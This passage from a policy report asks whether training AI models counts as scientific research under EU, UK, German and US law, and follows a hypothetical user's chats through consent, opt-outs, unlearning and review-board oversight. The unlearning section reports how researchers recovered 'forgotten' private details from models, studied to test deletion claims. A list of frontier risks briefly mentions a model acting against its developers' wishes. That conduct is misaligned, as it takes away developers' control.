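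The governments still tried to describe research, however. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, moved the criteria into a recital, which guides courts but doesn't bind them as an article does. Under that recital, whether a project is research would depend on its objective characteristics and "not rely solely on the declaration of the controller". This was aimed at companies that call their product work research when it suits them.

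The same draft could make the research label more valuable. At present, a controller that collected data directly from people must tell them about a new use, however inconvenient that is. Under the February recitals, a controller reusing such data for scientific research could publish a general notice instead if telling each person was impossible or took disproportionate effort. An AI company would struggle to make that case for Ines's chats, since it has her email address. It might have a stronger case for users who closed their accounts years ago.

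In April the government chairing the negotiations restored a definition because several other governments had asked for one. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note to the other governments, the new version drew on their comments and on the Board's guidelines, published days earlier. The new definition's principles largely matched the Board's factors, including the two missing from the Commission's text.

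The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, adds in its recitals that researchers should be "free from undue pressure". The draft follows the Board in accepting private research, commercial uses and trade secrets. Consent to take part in a study should serve as a safeguard "to the extent necessary", and is separate from consent as a legal basis under the GDPR.

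One change since February favors companies. The warning about relying on the controller's declaration has been replaced by a statement that the controller should assess and substantiate, case by case, that it is doing research. The assessment must still consider objective characteristics, but the company makes it first, and an outsider would have to find out about it before challenging it.

Some business groups complain that the Council's definition would in practice exclude companies from the research rules. The June recitals don't support that as a general claim, since a drug trial like the one in the Board's guidelines would fit them well. The complaint is closer to the truth for frontier developers, whose engineers work to a release date, and the recitals don't explain when ordinary commercial pressure like this becomes undue.

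The governments did not adopt the June draft. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that a group led by Germany asked for more time. The governments agreed on a mandate on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). In November, Science Europe welcomed the mandate's progress on the definition but asked for changes so that basic, exploratory and reproducibility research would clearly qualify. Definitions that stress novelty leave a gap for reproducibility research, because a scientist who repeats someone else's experiment may find nothing new and still do useful work.

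The privacy group noyb called a different part of the mandate, a clause letting AI developers rely on legitimate interest, a "digital expropriation" of Europeans (noyb's *AI* (2026)). If that clause becomes law, developers will have less need to justify training as research, though they could still invoke the research label to reuse chats for a new purpose or resist erasure requests.

### Rival definitions in the Parliament

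Two members of the European Parliament share responsibility for the Omnibus. They are Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the center-right European People's Party (EPP), and Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat. Their joint draft report of June 2026 left the Commission's definition largely unchanged. Each has since proposed a replacement, and Wyber describes the two as opposed.

Salla's definition follows the OECD's template for research and development in the Frascati Manual, which tells statisticians what to count when they measure a country's research spending. The EPP amendments define research as either work to acquire new knowledge with no application in view or original investigation directed at a practical aim, and they drop the public interest condition. This definition is a sensible way to count spending, because a government wants to know what its companies invest in. It is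 less suitable for deciding what a company may do with someone's medical questions, because measuring spending doesn't involve the person who asked them.

Kaljurand deletes the sentence that allows a commercial interest, and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest. A related Social Democrat amendment to the recitals would have research data "functionally separated from commercial monetization, tracking, or profiling activities". Under that rule, a developer's safety team could probably study a sample of chats if nobody used them for anything else. Training a model for sale could not qualify, because the training is itself part of the commercial activity.

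The Commission's text doesn't mention AI, and the amendments on that point range widely. Wolters Kluwer counts 22 amendments to the definition across four committees, four of which simply delete it. Among the others:

- Bart Groothuis and other members of the liberal Renew group would state that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems may be a topic of scientific research if it meets the definition's other conditions.
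- Several members would accept such work as research only until the product goes on the market.
- Members on the far left and far right would exclude the development and training of AI altogether.

The Renew wording would change little, since it counts AI training as research only when the training already meets the definition of research. It might stop an authority from rejecting a claim without considering it, but a developer would still have to meet the rest of the definition.

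The limit at market release would matter more for the four activities. Pretraining and the work of paid raters mostly happen before a company releases a model, while live tests usually happen on models already in use. Training on conversations is harder to classify, because the chats come from a released model but are used to train one that isn't yet on sale. A company could argue that only the new model counts.

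Excluding all AI training would solve the commercial problem but would also exclude a public hospital that trains a small model on brain scans to predict seizures, with an ethics committee's approval and a plan to publish. Wyber, writing from the perspective of Knowledge Rights 21, which represents researchers, universities and libraries, adds that the exclusion fits badly with the Commission's campaign to attract AI researchers to Europe. That argument is weaker than the hospital example, because most AI researchers a government wants to attract could do their work without privileged access to personal data.

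Wyber also objects to deleting the definition, because authorities and courts would still decide case by case what counts as research, which researchers already find uncertain. This is a fair complaint from a university library, but deletion may be safer for someone like Ines. It would leave the Board's six factors in place, and a broad definition in the GDPR itself would override them.

Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council. In March 2026, national leaders asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages by the end of that year. Wolters Kluwer doubts that research will decide whether the talks succeed, so the final definition may depend more on bargaining over other clauses than on anyone's view of science.

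### The British Act and the public interest test

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR to define scientific research as "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether it is publicly or privately funded and whether or not it is commercial. This includes technological development and applied research, so far as they can reasonably be described as scientific. Public health studies count only if they are also in the public interest.

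Viscount Colville of Culross, an independent member of the House of Lords, wanted to extend that last condition to all scientific research. He worried that AI companies would reuse people's data to build products and call it science. The Lords accepted his amendment in January 2025, but the government opposed it, arguing that researchers often can't show in advance that their work will benefit the public, especially in basic science, and that a new test would burden them. The House of Commons, where the government has a large majority, removed the amendment, and the Act passed without it in June.

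Ministers assured Parliament that the Act gave no "blanket approval" to AI training. This is correct, because an AI company has to show that its work can reasonably be described as scientific, and the usual safeguards for research still apply. But the assurance doesn't specify which training runs would qualify. A British court, which may sometimes consult a minister's statement when an Act is ambiguous, would learn from this one only that not every training run does.

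The amendment might not have done as much as Colville hoped. "Public interest" is a loose term, and a company whose stated mission is to benefit humanity could easily have argued that its work qualified. Still, the amendment would have given a regulator grounds to ask what the public was getting from a particular training run and how it would find out, which the Act as passed does not.

The word "reasonably" leaves much to the regulator's judgment. Before the Act, the Information Commissioner's guidance on research suggested looking at activities such as designing experiments, standards such as ethics committee approval and peer review, and access to published results. A secretive developer would do well on the first and badly on the other two. The Commissioner also used to give market research and customer satisfaction surveys as examples of commercial research that didn't qualify, and many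 live tests would fall into those categories. The Act mentions none of these indicators, so a company could argue that Parliament chose a looser test. A live test with random assignment is also more scientific than most satisfaction surveys.

A man in Leeds might post on the same epilepsy forum as Ines and use the same chatbot. If the Council's approach prevails in Brussels, the company's reuse of his chats could count as scientific research and its reuse of hers as ordinary commercial work, even though both sets of chats went into the same model on the same day.

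### The LAION photographs

The question also came up in copyright law. Text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large amounts of material, usually requires copying that material first. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone make these copies unless the rights holder has reserved that right, usually in machine-readable form for online material. Article 3 lets research organizations make them for scientific research, and rights holders can't opt out. Germany put the research exception into section 60d of its Copyright Act.

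LAION, a German non-profit association, built a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs for training AI. It took links to pictures on the web, downloaded each picture, and used software to check whether its description matched. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued after LAION downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website whose terms prohibited automated downloading (Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*).

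The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the case in September 2024. It understood scientific research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge. Building a dataset produces little new knowledge by itself, but the judges thought it enough that the work aimed at knowledge somebody would gain later, as data collection often does. The court considered the purpose non-commercial because LAION had published the dataset free of charge, even though companies might also train their products on it.

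In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal and confirmed that LAION, as a non-commercial association for AI research, could rely on section 60d (Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*). It also found that the agency's ban, written in ordinary prose, was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, so LAION could also have relied on the general exception.

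The regional court's reasoning about later knowledge is broad, because almost any collection of data could help someone learn something eventually, and a company could say the same of its pretraining corpus. The rest of section 60d keeps the exception narrow. Under the text in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a research organization is a university, an institute or another body that conducts scientific research, and it can qualify by pursuing non-commercial purposes. A frontier developer selling subscriptions would fail that condition however careful its experiments were, and would be unlikely to meet the alternatives, such as putting all its profits back into research.

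The judgments concerned building a dataset, which is a separate act from training a model on it. The distinction matters because the arrangement somewhat resembles the one that worried Grimmelmann after the Facebook study, with one organization doing what another couldn't. LAION's dataset contains links and descriptions, not pictures, so a company that wants to train on the pictures must download them again and needs its own legal permission to do so. If LAION had distributed copies, the loophole would be wider.

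The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In September, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the judges seemed ready to send questions on the research exception and on opt-outs to the EU's Court of Justice. The federal court will announce its decision on 17 December, according to *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026).

Meanwhile the research exception may be losing its importance for companies. In November Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice, gave his opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google (Szpunar (2026), *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He thought the questions about training were inadmissible, because nothing showed that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, but he answered them anyway. In his view Article 4, the general exception, usually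 permits training on protected works if the developer has lawful access and doesn't take them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites (Cornelißen (2026), *EuGH-Gutachten*). The Court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to. In 2025 a Munich court took a stricter view, holding that the general exception covers assembling the training data but not the training itself. An appeal is pending.

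If Szpunar is right, copyright law would allow a company to train on Ines's posts without calling the training research. The label would matter only if the forum's owner had opted out. An AI company could not copy the forum then, but a university still could in order to study it.

### Where the definitions agree and conflict

All these definitions emphasize method, and none excludes a project merely because someone may later profit from the results. They differ on how much it matters who does the work. The table applies each definition to an ordinary training run by a company that sells the model and keeps its methods secret.

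| Definition | Can commercial work qualify? | What else matters most | The company's training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission, November 2025 | Yes | Aim of adding to general knowledge and wellbeing | Decent case |
| Council draft, June 2026 | Yes | Independence, openness, method | Weak case |
| Salla | Yes | New knowledge | Depends on what the run is meant to find out |
| Kaljurand | The sentence allowing it is gone | Autonomy, public interest | Almost certainly not research |
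| UK Act | Yes | Whether "scientific" is a reasonable description | Arguable |
| German copyright exception | Generally no | The kind of organization | Not covered |

The conflicts exist within countries too. British copyright law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so a London company's work could count as scientific research under data protection law but fall outside the copyright exception when it copies the same page. Some of this makes sense because the two laws affect different people. The copyright exception affects photographers and publishers, who could lose sales, while the GDPR's research rules reduce the control that people like Ines have over their data, and most of them have no sales to lose. A single definition for both laws would have to ignore that difference.

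Wyber expects a definition of research in the GDPR to become a reference point for other EU laws, including a planned act on the European Research Area and a possible new copyright exception for research. Members of Parliament who are thinking about chatbots when they vote on Article 4(38) may therefore also be deciding what university libraries can copy.

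## What consent to model training would require

If a company had to treat training as research on people, it would need their informed consent or a review board's permission to do without it. The Common Rule's requirements for both are in section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). Researchers have to ask people before the study starts, in language they can understand, and give them time to think it over. The form has to open with the facts most likely to matter to someone who is deciding, and it can't make people give up their legal rights. Researchers must also explain:

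- that this is research, what it is for, how long it will last and what will happen
- the foreseeable risks, and any benefits to the person or to others
- any alternatives that might suit the person better
- how far they will keep records confidential
- in riskier studies, whether injured people will get treatment or compensation
- whom to contact with questions
- that taking part is voluntary, and that the person can stop at any time without penalty
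- whether they may remove names from the data and reuse it later without asking again

An honest consent form for Ines's chats could be short. The company would tell her that it wants to use her messages to improve a product it sells, that the model might repeat something she wrote, though this is unlikely, and that she would benefit no more than any other user. A promise that she can stop at any time would be harder to keep, because the company can stop using her new chats but can't easily remove the old ones from a model it has already trained.

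### When a review board can waive consent

UCSF's *Waiving Informed Consent*, guidance from a Californian medical university, lists the Common Rule's five conditions for waiving consent. The risk must be minimal, and researchers must be unable to do the study practicably without the waiver. If they use identifiable information, they must also be unable to do the study practicably without the identifying details. The waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare, and researchers should inform people afterwards where appropriate. The older text in CSUSM's *Waiver Regulations* lacks the condition about identifying details, which is a recent addition.

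Most cases depend on whether obtaining consent is practicable. Emory University's *Waiver of Consent* repeats 2008 advice from SACHRP, the former federal advisory committee, that review boards should ask, among other things, whether the people concerned would generally object if they knew about the waiver. SACHRP also warned against treating consent as impracticable merely because asking would be slow, costly or inconvenient.

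**Pretraining on web text** would probably get a waiver. A company can't find and ask the people who wrote billions of pages, some of whom are anonymous or dead, and for most of them the risk is small. A board might still ask why the company needs Ines's name next to her account of a seizure. SACHRP's question about objections is harder to answer. In a 2018 survey of Twitter users, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes found that most had not known that researchers use public tweets, and most thought researchers should ask permission. Their answers depended heavily on the details of the research, and the survey was about academics, so it is weak evidence of how people would judge a company that sells the result. Still, a board could not assume that nobody minds.

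A company would have to get real consent from paid raters, because it already sends them instructions and payment and can send them a consent form too. It would have to warn them about disturbing material and let them stop without losing what they had already earned.

**Live tests** are nearly as clear. The company can reach every user through the app, so its best argument for a waiver is that people behave differently when they know about a test. Someone warned that the chatbot may flatter them, for example, will discount its compliments. But a board can alter consent instead of waiving it. The company could invite users into a testing program, tell them that versions will differ without saying how, and explain each test afterwards. The results would be less accurate because volunteers aren't typical users, but the study would still be possible. A board would probably still waive consent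 for a test of two button colors, but it would have much less reason to do so for a test of how a chatbot answers people in distress, where the risk may not be minimal.

Boards would disagree about **training on conversations**. SACHRP expected them to waive consent for studies of this kind, and there is a precedent in hospital research. Boards generally waive consent for research on existing patient files if the information isn't particularly sensitive, the researcher protects it, and the study wouldn't be practicable without the waiver, according to material collected by the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), which supports the work of the FDA. Some university hospitals tell all incoming patients that researchers may look at their records, and others let patients refuse.

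Ines's questions about her medication are sensitive, and the company can ask for her consent whenever she opens the app. In 2025 Anthropic showed existing Claude users a notice about training on their chats and required them to choose a setting by a deadline to keep using the service. A company that has asked all its users can hardly tell a board that asking is impracticable. It could say that too few people would agree, or that those who agreed would be unrepresentative. Such bias is a problem for a medical study that estimates how common a side effect is, but it matters less for a chatbot, because the company can check whether a model trained on volunteers' chats works well for everyone else.

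### Broad and dynamic consent inside a chatbot

Ordinary consent covers a particular study, but a company that collects a chat today may not know which model it will use that chat to train next year. Medical researchers who store blood samples have the same problem. They often ask for broad consent, which covers a field of future research instead of one named study. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines, researchers who rely on broad consent have to follow the ethical standards of their field and add safeguards to make up for the vagueness. With dynamic consent, researchers go back to ask people about each project, or part of one, once they know its purpose. The Board allows researchers to combine the two.

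The Common Rule has its own form of broad consent for storing and reusing identifiable information. If someone refuses it, a review board can't later waive consent for storing that person's information or using it in further research. Ines's refusal would therefore bind the company, but if the company never asked her, it could still apply for a waiver. The rule is meant to ensure that refusals are respected, but it gives researchers a reason not to ask. Few American institutions have adopted broad consent, partly because they would have to keep track of everyone who refused.

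A chatbot company can offer either kind of consent much more easily than a hospital can, because it is in constant contact with its users. When Ines signs up, the app could ask her separately, with no answers preselected, whether the company may train models on her chats, whether its safety researchers may study them, and whether it may include her in tests of new versions. She might agree only to the safety research. Before a large training run, the app could tell her which months of chats the company plans to use and let her remove a conversation about her seizures.

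*How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024), a study of messaging apps, recommends several parts of this design. It proposes that messaging services ask users to opt in before training on their data, keep this choice separate from the choice to use AI features, and ask again after a reasonable time. It also says companies should make clear that opting out affects only future training, since data already used in training stays in the model.

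If an app asked for consent before every minor model update, users would quickly learn to dismiss the requests, as they do with consent banners on European websites. It would be more sensible to ask for broad consent once a year and to ask again only when something important changes, for example if the company wants to use voice recordings or share chats with outside academics.

In Europe, only scientific researchers can use broad consent. A company doing ordinary commercial training has to ask for consent to a specific purpose, and "training our future general-purpose models" may not be specific enough, since people will use such models for almost anything. The company also can't count silence as agreement. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. A training switch that is on by default has the same defect, which is one reason companies prefer to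 rely on legitimate interest.

### Withdrawing from a trained model

Research participants can leave a study whenever they like, but the Office for Human Research Protections lets researchers keep and analyze the data they collected before a participant left, as long as the approved plan covers the analysis. If training were research under the Common Rule, a user could stop an AI company from using her future chats, but she probably couldn't make it remove earlier ones from a finished model. The GDPR gives her a stronger claim to have her data erased, subject to exceptions for research.

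Removing a text's influence from a finished model is difficult because training spreads that influence across a very large number of settings. Researchers call the attempt machine unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term should mean producing a model that is indistinguishable, or nearly indistinguishable, from one trained again without the deleted data. Many methods described as unlearning only teach a model not to give certain answers. A model trained on stolen solutions to math problems, for example, could refuse to repeat those solutions and still be better at math because of them.

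Retraining from scratch meets the definition, but it is too expensive to do for a frontier model every time somebody withdraws consent. A cheaper method splits the data into portions called shards and trains a small model on each, so the company has to retrain only the model that used the withdrawn data. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but gives the company more models to train and maintain.

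*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a language model in which each data owner trains a separate module on its own data, so that the developer can later run the model without that module. This would suit a publisher or a forum. If Ines's epilepsy forum had supplied its own module, the forum's owner could withdraw all the posts at once, but Ines couldn't withdraw only hers.

Most other unlearning methods adjust the finished model. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people, gave each a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained two existing models until the models had memorized all the details. They then applied the methods to remove some of the details and tried to recover them.

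One method for making a model forget postcodes seemed to work perfectly, because the model produced nonsense when researchers asked for one. But the method had worked by making the right answer very unlikely, so the researchers recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes by picking the least likely letter or digit at each step. They had also trained a model without the details, and it contained nothing to recover.

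Another method, preference optimization, trains a model to say it doesn't know. The researchers got around this by making the model choose its most likely answer from a list of valid letters, digits or blood types. In the table, a score of 0 means every answer was right, and higher scores mean the answers were further off.

| Detail the model was supposed to forget | Error when asked normally | Error when limited to valid answers |
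| --- | --- | --- |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |

These results overstate the danger to Ines in some ways. The test covered only five people's postcodes, the researchers had deliberately trained the models to memorize the data, and they could see the probability the model gave to every possible next character. Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot usually can't see these probabilities, but the company's own engineers, or anyone who stole the model, could. One of the five methods, negative preference optimization, held up better, though it also left traces.

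An ordinary user may be able to get around unlearning by switching languages. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used English text to remove facts about fictional authors from a Llama 3 model. The model passed the standard test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi script. Removal in Hindi worked in Hindi but didn't carry over reliably to the other languages. A company that honored Ines's request in English would also need to check Portuguese.

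Proving that unlearning has worked is also difficult. A common check uses a statistical test to try to tell the deleted records from records the model never saw. A score of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, applied this test to models they had retrained without the records, which should have scored about 0.5. On one collection of book passages the score was as low as 0.122, apparently because the comparison passages were of a different kind. An auditor relying on that test would have wrongly accused a company of failing to delete the records. Where the test was reliable, Gulati and Wunder tried three unlearning methods, and none of the settings they tried removed the records' influence without making the model more than 10% worse by a standard measure. The models were small, with 200 records to forget in each run.

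*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that larger models keep more of their usefulness after unlearning without systematically remembering more of what they were supposed to forget. If that holds for frontier models, removal may become more practical. For now, a company that promised Ines full withdrawal couldn't show that it had kept its promise.

A waiting period would help more than a promise. If a company kept new chats out of training for 60 days, for example, Ines could change her mind while deletion was still easy. The company could also tell her before each training run that this was her last chance to keep her chats out of that model. Neither measure would require better unlearning methods.

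### Opt-out switches

When training isn't classed as research, most people are asked for consent through a switch in a settings menu, if at all. Anthropic's 2025 notice of new terms had a large button for accepting and, below it, a smaller training switch that was already on. A user in a hurry could agree to have their chats stored for five years with one click. Turning the switch off later keeps new chats out of future training but doesn't affect models already trained.

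Other companies used similar arrangements in 2025. ChatGPT trained on users' chats unless they turned off a switch labeled "Improve the model for everyone". In Google's Gemini app, the setting that stopped training also stopped the app from keeping a lasting history of the user's chats, so users who opted out lost a useful feature. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not train on business customers' chats by default, so companies can evidently build good models without them.

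The big chatbot companies don't routinely publish how many users turn training off, but research on defaults suggests the number is small. In a 2003 experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, but when they had to opt out, 82% remained donors. With no default, 79% agreed, so in that case the opt-out default happened to match what most people wanted.

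Presumed consent may be harder to justify for training on personal data. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, only 7% said they wanted Meta to use their data to train AI. The group that commissioned the survey, noyb, is fighting Meta in court and so has an interest in the result, and people often say they care more about privacy than their behavior suggests. Even so, if the true figure is anywhere near 7%, a default of "yes" is hard to defend as a guess about what users want.

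Websites provide better data, because the files they use to opt out are public. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found that between 0.70% and 3.82% opted out of AI training, depending on the country. When a hosting or software provider opted its customers out by default, the opt-out stayed on 60% to 95% of their sites, but when owners had to turn it on themselves, at most 2.1% did. In the Czech Republic, providers' defaults produced 78% of all opt-outs.

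These figures describe site owners, not the people who write on the sites. They show that an opt-out, or the lack of one, is weak evidence of anyone's wishes. If Ines's forum runs on software that blocks AI crawlers by default, her posts are protected even though neither she nor the owner chose that. Her posts are probably unprotected if the software has no such default.

### Meta's European posts and the Cologne ruling

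In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its models on EU adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram, and on their conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. Meta notified users and gave them a form for objecting, but it relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis instead of asking for consent.

A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from using the public posts, and on 23 May the judges refused. They accepted that developing AI was a legitimate aim and that Meta had no equally effective but less intrusive way to achieve it, because a model needs enormous amounts of text and nobody can fully anonymize that much. In weighing this against users' interests, they counted in Meta's favor that the posts were already public, that Meta removed details such as names and email addresses, and that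 users could object or make their posts private. They also considered that Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Meta, did not plan to intervene.

The consumer association also argued that many posts contain health information and other sensitive data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The judges thought this protection did not block such large-scale, untargeted collection until the person concerned asked for removal. That puts the burden on people who may not know they are in the data. If a friend mentioned Ines's epilepsy in a public post, the friend could object to the use of that post, but Ines would never have seen the notice if she had no Facebook account.

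The ruling came in urgent proceedings, so the judges made only a preliminary assessment, and other courts may disagree. It is also of limited use to a company that scrapes the web, because the judges relied partly on Meta's ability to reach most of the people concerned through its own apps. A developer that collected Ines's forum posts has no app through which to tell her, and she would have to find each developer's form herself.

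### The European clause on legitimate interest

The Digital Omnibus would settle part of the consent question by law. The European Commission's original proposal included a new article, 88c, confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a company would have had to limit the data it used, guard against the model disclosing what it retained, and give people an unconditional right to object. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the think tank CERRE, counts the clause as a gain because it confirms that companies can train on a large scale without consent. The campaign group EDRi feared in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the clause would push consent aside and make the right to object useless.

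In April 2026, national governments explicitly opposed the clause (Agence Europe, 2026), although the EU's data protection authorities had supported it in February on condition that it included safeguards. By September the governments' draft mentioned legitimate interest for AI only in a recital, and business groups complained in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that this gave companies too little certainty. In October the governments reversed their position and restored the clause as Article 88bis.

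Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the October version as less sweeping than its critics suggest. A company would still have to weigh its interest against the interests of the people concerned. A training set could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. That fallback may well become the norm, because unlearning works poorly.

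noyb reads the same clause as an automatic permission, under which the interests of AI companies would usually win. It overstates its case in places. For instance, it writes that Germany supported the text, while *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany voted against it. But noyb makes a good point about the right to object. The governments refer only to the GDPR's existing right, under which Ines has to give reasons connected to her own situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The Commission's version would have let her refuse without giving any reason, which is much closer to what a research participant can do.

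The European Parliament could still restore that stronger right. Its political groups remained far apart in October, when the governments were close to agreement, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

### Internal research under American state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but around twenty states have passed their own. Many resemble Virginia's, which lets people opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some kinds of profiling. It also requires consent before a company processes sensitive data, such as a diagnosis. It does not give people a specific right to opt out of training. Nor does it cover publicly available information, so Ines's forum posts would largely fall outside it.

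Virginia's law also exempts "internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology". A company could argue that training a chatbot on its users' conversations qualifies. The data use must still be necessary and proportionate, but the company doesn't have to use a review board, plan to publish or contribute to general knowledge. California similarly counts internal research for technological development among the business purposes for which a company may use personal information. These laws treat ordinary product work as research, which relieves companies of some duties and gives them no new ones.

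Since July 2026, companies covered by Connecticut's privacy law have had to state in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models. The new rule doesn't give users a right to refuse that training.

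## Who would review a training run, and for what

Under the Common Rule, only a review board can waive consent, so if training became regulated research, a board would largely decide how Ines's posts and chats were treated. It would work from a fixed list of questions that omits most of what people fear about frontier models.

### What a board has to decide

An institutional review board must have at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns lie outside science, and someone with no tie to the institution. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. Unless a study qualifies for a faster procedure, a majority of the members must meet to review it, and most of those present must approve it.

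Under the criteria in eCFR, a board may approve a study only if:

- the design is sound and keeps risks to subjects low
- those risks are reasonable given the likely benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge
- the researchers choose subjects fairly
- they will obtain and document consent, or have a valid waiver
- they will monitor the data for signs of harm, where appropriate
- they will protect privacy and confidentiality, where appropriate
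- they have added safeguards for people who are easily pressured, such as children or the very poor

An institutional review board can demand changes to a study, reject it, send someone to watch it, and suspend it after unexpected serious harm. The institution's managers may block a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one that it has rejected. Few AI companies have a comparable board, where five people, one of them an outsider, could stop a project that the chief executive wanted.

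SACHRP expected boards to review training on conversations under the faster procedure, in which a single reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it.

### The clause on long-range effects

When a board weighs risks against benefits, it should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation's example is the effect of research on public policy, which suggests why the drafters wanted a limit. Suppose a criminologist wants to interview former prisoners about whether long sentences deter crime. Without the clause, board members who disliked the likely answer could block the interviews on the grounds that a future sentencing law might hurt people, and five unelected people would be deciding which facts the public may learn.

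The clause suits the criminologist but fits a frontier model badly. The interviews could hurt the former prisoners, and the board can deal with that. The most serious dangers of a frontier model, such as helping someone attack a hospital's computers, putting people out of work or acting against its developers' wishes, mostly threaten people who took no part in making it. Eto, Miller and colleagues, who work on research oversight and medical AI, write in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (2026) that AI shifts risk from individual research subjects to the larger populations that its decisions affect.

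It would make little difference if the clause didn't cover a finished model, because the criteria mention only risks "to subjects". One could argue that it doesn't, since a model is a product and selling it is different from applying knowledge in the way a legislature applies a study of sentencing. But if a chatbot in a live test persuaded a user to empty a joint bank account, the user would be a subject and the spouse still wouldn't. The regulation goes slightly further once a study has begun, since boards need procedures for reporting unexpected problems that involve risks to subjects "or others".

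The criteria also let a board consider the benefits of later use but not the harms. A board may count the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favor, and that importance usually depends on how the knowledge will be used. A company could therefore tell the board that its model will speed up medical research, but the board could not consider the chance that the same model will help somebody make a pathogen.

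Changing the HHS text alone would not remove the limit everywhere, because other agencies have their own copies of the Common Rule. The Justice Department's version, also in eCFR, has the same clause. But the clause restricts only the review board, so an institution can set up another body to consider a project's effects on society and, on that body's advice, refuse a study the board has approved.

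### One training run before a board

Suppose a federal agency makes compliance with the Common Rule a condition of a contract, and the company behind Ines's chatbot has to submit its next model. The run will use 10 trillion tokens of web text, chats from three million users and the judgments of 2,000 paid raters, and the company plans 40 live tests of the result. Its file would need to contain:

- the aim, method and size of the run
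- every source of data, with the filters that remove names and duplicates
- the raters' pay and contracts, and samples of the worst material they will read
- the consent forms, or the argument for a waiver
- what will vary in each live test, whom the company will leave out, and what result would end it
- who can see the chats, and how often smaller models trained on similar data repeated private details

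| Question | Is it the board's business? | Could the board answer it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can raters stop reading violent material without losing their pay? | Yes | Yes, from the contracts |
| Should users choose whether the company trains on their chats? | Yes | Yes |
| Might the model repeat what Ines wrote about her seizures? | Yes | Partly, from tests on smaller models |
| When should a live test on distressed users stop? | Yes | Yes, if the company measures distress |
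| How important is the knowledge? | Yes | Hardly, if the company keeps it secret |
| Could the finished model help criminals break into a bank? | No | Not reliably before training |
| Will it put translators out of work? | No | No |

A board would be useful on the first four questions. Raters in poor countries might count as economically disadvantaged, in which case the company would have to show that the pay didn't push them into work they would otherwise refuse. The fifth question could be awkward for a secretive developer, because if nobody outside the company will learn anything from the run, the board has few benefits to weigh against the risks beyond what the subjects gain.

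Even without the clause, a board would struggle with the last two questions, because the company doesn't know exactly what a model can do until it has trained it. If the board met before training, it would have to rely on forecasts. If it met after training but before release, it could look at test results, but by then the company would have spent the money and would be keen to sell.

The board would also have to decide what it was approving. Approving each run would be clumsy, because researchers must report changes to the board and normally wait for approval before making them. At Mount Sinai's medical school in New York, the median time to review a change was 36 days when the full board handled it and seven days when it didn't, according to the *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report*. Engineers who discover a faulty dataset in the third week of a run can't wait a month to remove it. The exception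 to prior approval covers only immediate hazards to subjects, so the company would have to get a range of possible changes approved in advance.

Approving **each dataset** would suit pretraining better. At hospitals that store blood samples, a board often approves the collection and the conditions for using it, and later studies draw on it. One careful review of the epilepsy forum would then cover several models. But the board would learn nothing about a live test from reviewing a dataset.

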